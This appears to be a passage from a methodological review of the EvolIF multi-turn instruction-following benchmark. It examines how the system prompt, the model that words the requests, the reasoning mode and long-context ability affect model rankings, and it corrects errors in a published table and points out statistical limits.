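Recovery in particular depends on the order of the turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, includes a similar measure, the chance that a wrong answer is immediately followed by another. This equals 100% minus the pooled recovery rate, so it also depends on turn order.

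Other benchmarks already report intervals of this kind. Xu and colleagues resample whole tasks, each a conversation with one graded reply, and Canaverde and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for accuracy at each turn. Such intervals account for chance variation in the choice of scripts and in the model's replies, but not for choices that affect the whole test, such as the system prompt.

### The system prompt

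Jia and colleagues ran three models with and without EvolIF's system prompt on 50 randomly chosen conversations.

| Score | Gemini-3-Pro, with | Without | DeepSeek-V3.2, with | Without | Llama-4-Maverick, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns survived | 15.64 | 10.96 | 8.94 | 8.16 | 7.22 | 7.72 |
| Partial credit | 13.41 | 8.55 | 6.57 | 5.78 | 4.49 | 5.06 |
| Correct turns | 10.66 | 6.80 | 4.94 | 4.36 | 3.36 | 3.76 |
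| Longest run | 6.64 | 5.02 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 2.50 | 2.74 |
| Recovery | 24.98% | 21.52% | 16.25% | 17.68% | 15.87% | 17.41% |
| Reliability | 61.49% | 52.22% | 46.27% | 43.27% | 35.65% | 37.54% |

The table corrects two errors in the ACL version, where partial credit and correct turns are swapped for Gemini-3-Pro with the prompt and for Llama-4-Maverick without it. The published figures are impossible because partial credit can't be lower than the number of correct turns. CSR also confirms the correction. Gemini-3-Pro's 15.64 turns at a CSR of 85.72% give 13.41 points of partial credit, which the published table lists under correct turns.

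Without the prompt, Gemini-3-Pro lost 4.68 turns and more than nine points of reliability, which is probably more than chance would produce on 50 conversations. The changes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick are small enough to be due to chance. Jia and colleagues suggest that the prompt helps more capable models most. The three results fit that explanation, but only the Gemini-3-Pro result is clear.

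Gemini-3-Pro lasted 2.80 turns longer than DeepSeek-V3.2 without the prompt, compared with 6.70 turns longer with it. Without the prompt, Gemini-3-Pro's reliability was 52.22%, slightly below the 54.54% that third-place MiniMax-M2 achieved with the prompt on the full set. The published check doesn't include MiniMax-M2 or GPT-5, which might also have lost points without the prompt. The gap between the top models and the rest therefore depends partly on a message that many real users would never write.

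### Who words the requests, and in what style

Three models worded 50 conversations each. Jia and colleagues compare the results for three of the tested models:

| Tested model | Score | Worded by GPT-4.1 | By Gemini-2.5-Flash | By DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reliability | 67.27% | 64.85% | 67.07% |
| | Turns survived | 18.98 | 19.36 | 19.62 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Reliability | 62.63% | 62.85% | 56.94% |
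| | Turns survived | 17.98 | 15.88 | 15.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reliability | 47.26% | 38.09% | 47.91% |
| | Turns survived | 8.98 | 7.94 | 9.00 |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini-3-Pro in reliability ranges from 2 to 10 points across the three sets. But each set contains different conversations, with different topics, constraints and user styles, so wording may not be the cause. A margin of error of about 5 points on each score could account for most of the variation. DeepSeek-V3.2's drop of more than nine points on the requests written by Gemini-2.5-Flash is the most likely to be a real difference between the sets.

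The broad ranking of models doesn't seem to depend on which model words the requests. Jia and colleagues report strong positive correlations between the three sets of requests in how they rank all ten models. The three models tested for favouritism were each most reliable on requests worded by a model from their own company, but by only 0.2 to 0.7 points over the next-best set, and two of them lasted longer on requests worded by another company's model.

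They also had GPT-4.1 classify the conversations as formal or informal. GPT-5's reliability was about the same on both. Five models did better on the formal conversations: Gemini-3-Pro, MiniMax-M2, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. The other four did better on the informal ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that formal requests are clearer and informal ones more engaging, but a five-to-four split is also about what chance would produce.

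A better test of wording would repeat the same scripts with different wording. Since EvolIF stores the constraints separately from the messages, each of the three models could word all 150 conversations in both a formal and an informal style. This would take little compute compared with running the tested models again.

The choice of simulated user can affect scores in other tests too. In the simulated shopping tasks of Zhang and colleagues, an agent using a method called Just Ask succeeded 58.3% of the time with a "dependent" user and 50.2% of the time with a "spontaneous" one. The dependent user also starts with more patience, so communication style may not explain the whole difference.

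### Reasoning mode

Some models can write out their reasoning before replying, and users or developers can often switch this on or off. Jia and colleagues don't compare the two settings in the ACL version.

Xu and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings on the 1,245 *ComplexIF* tasks that programs check. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model met every constraint.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
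|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% (off) | 28.0% (on) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% (off) | 37.6% (on) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% (low) | 23.1% (high) |

Reasoning helped the two Qwen models more than size did. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added only about 7 points. But reasoning also lengthened Qwen's average output from about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) to more than 5,000, which makes each reply slower and more expensive.

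The middle of EvolIF's ranking reflects the models' settings as much as the models themselves, because Jia and colleagues ran every model with its default settings. They used the reasoning version of Grok-4-Fast but the "Instruct" versions of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which reply without a separate reasoning stage. Those two models finished 2.40 and 1.44 points ahead of Grok-4-Fast in reliability. Reasoning raised the Qwen3.5 models' scores on *ComplexIF* by 12 to 15 points, so even a much smaller effect on EvolIF could change the order.

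### Long-context skill

A 20-turn conversation can become a long text, so EvolIF might simply measure how well models handle long texts. To check, Jia and colleagues compared models' reliability with their scores on LongBench Pro, a bilingual benchmark for that ability.

| Model | LongBench Pro | EvolIF reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.8% | 47.5% |
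| Kimi-K2 | 55.5% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 53.2% | 54.5% |

The correlation between skill with long texts and instruction following is 0.35, which the paper calls relatively weak and takes as a sign that following instructions requires additional abilities. Five models are far too few to support this. With five points, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to almost perfectly positive. Removing GPT-5 changes the correlation to −0.88, but four models are also too few to show that skill with long texts makes a model worse at following instructions. A correlation of 0.35 would be distinguishable from zero only with about 32 models or more.

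*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a more useful experiment, in which researchers lengthened four-turn conversations by repeating a turn without changing what the user wanted. Accuracy stayed about the same, but it fell when the user's intent changed. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that keeping up with changing requests is a separate difficulty, although repeated turns are an easy kind of extra text to handle.

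### Replications and newer models

No one seems to have published EvolIF results for models released in 2026 or repeated the test independently. Xu and colleagues cite EvolIF but don't run it. The published ranking therefore covers models that their makers have since replaced, for example Gemini-3-Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Kimi-K2 with Kimi-K2.6.

Newer models still have trouble with long conversations on other benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, released in March 2026, was the best of 11 models in Canaverde and colleagues' test. But its accuracy fell by 25% over 50 turns when three constraints applied from the start, and by 40% when the user added them one after another. It ended below 60% in both cases.

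*MTAC-IFBench* (2026) covers 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on multi-turn programming tasks. The models followed instructions less well as turns increased, but the stronger ones declined much less. The best models of 2025 also lasted longest in EvolIF. But a newer version isn't always much better. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly improved on Sonnet 4.5.

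EvolIF should be fairly easy to repeat because Jia and colleagues have published their code and data. Rerunning the original ten models, where they are still available, would show how much the scores vary between runs. Adding current models to the same run would show whether any outlasts GPT-5 by more than that variation.
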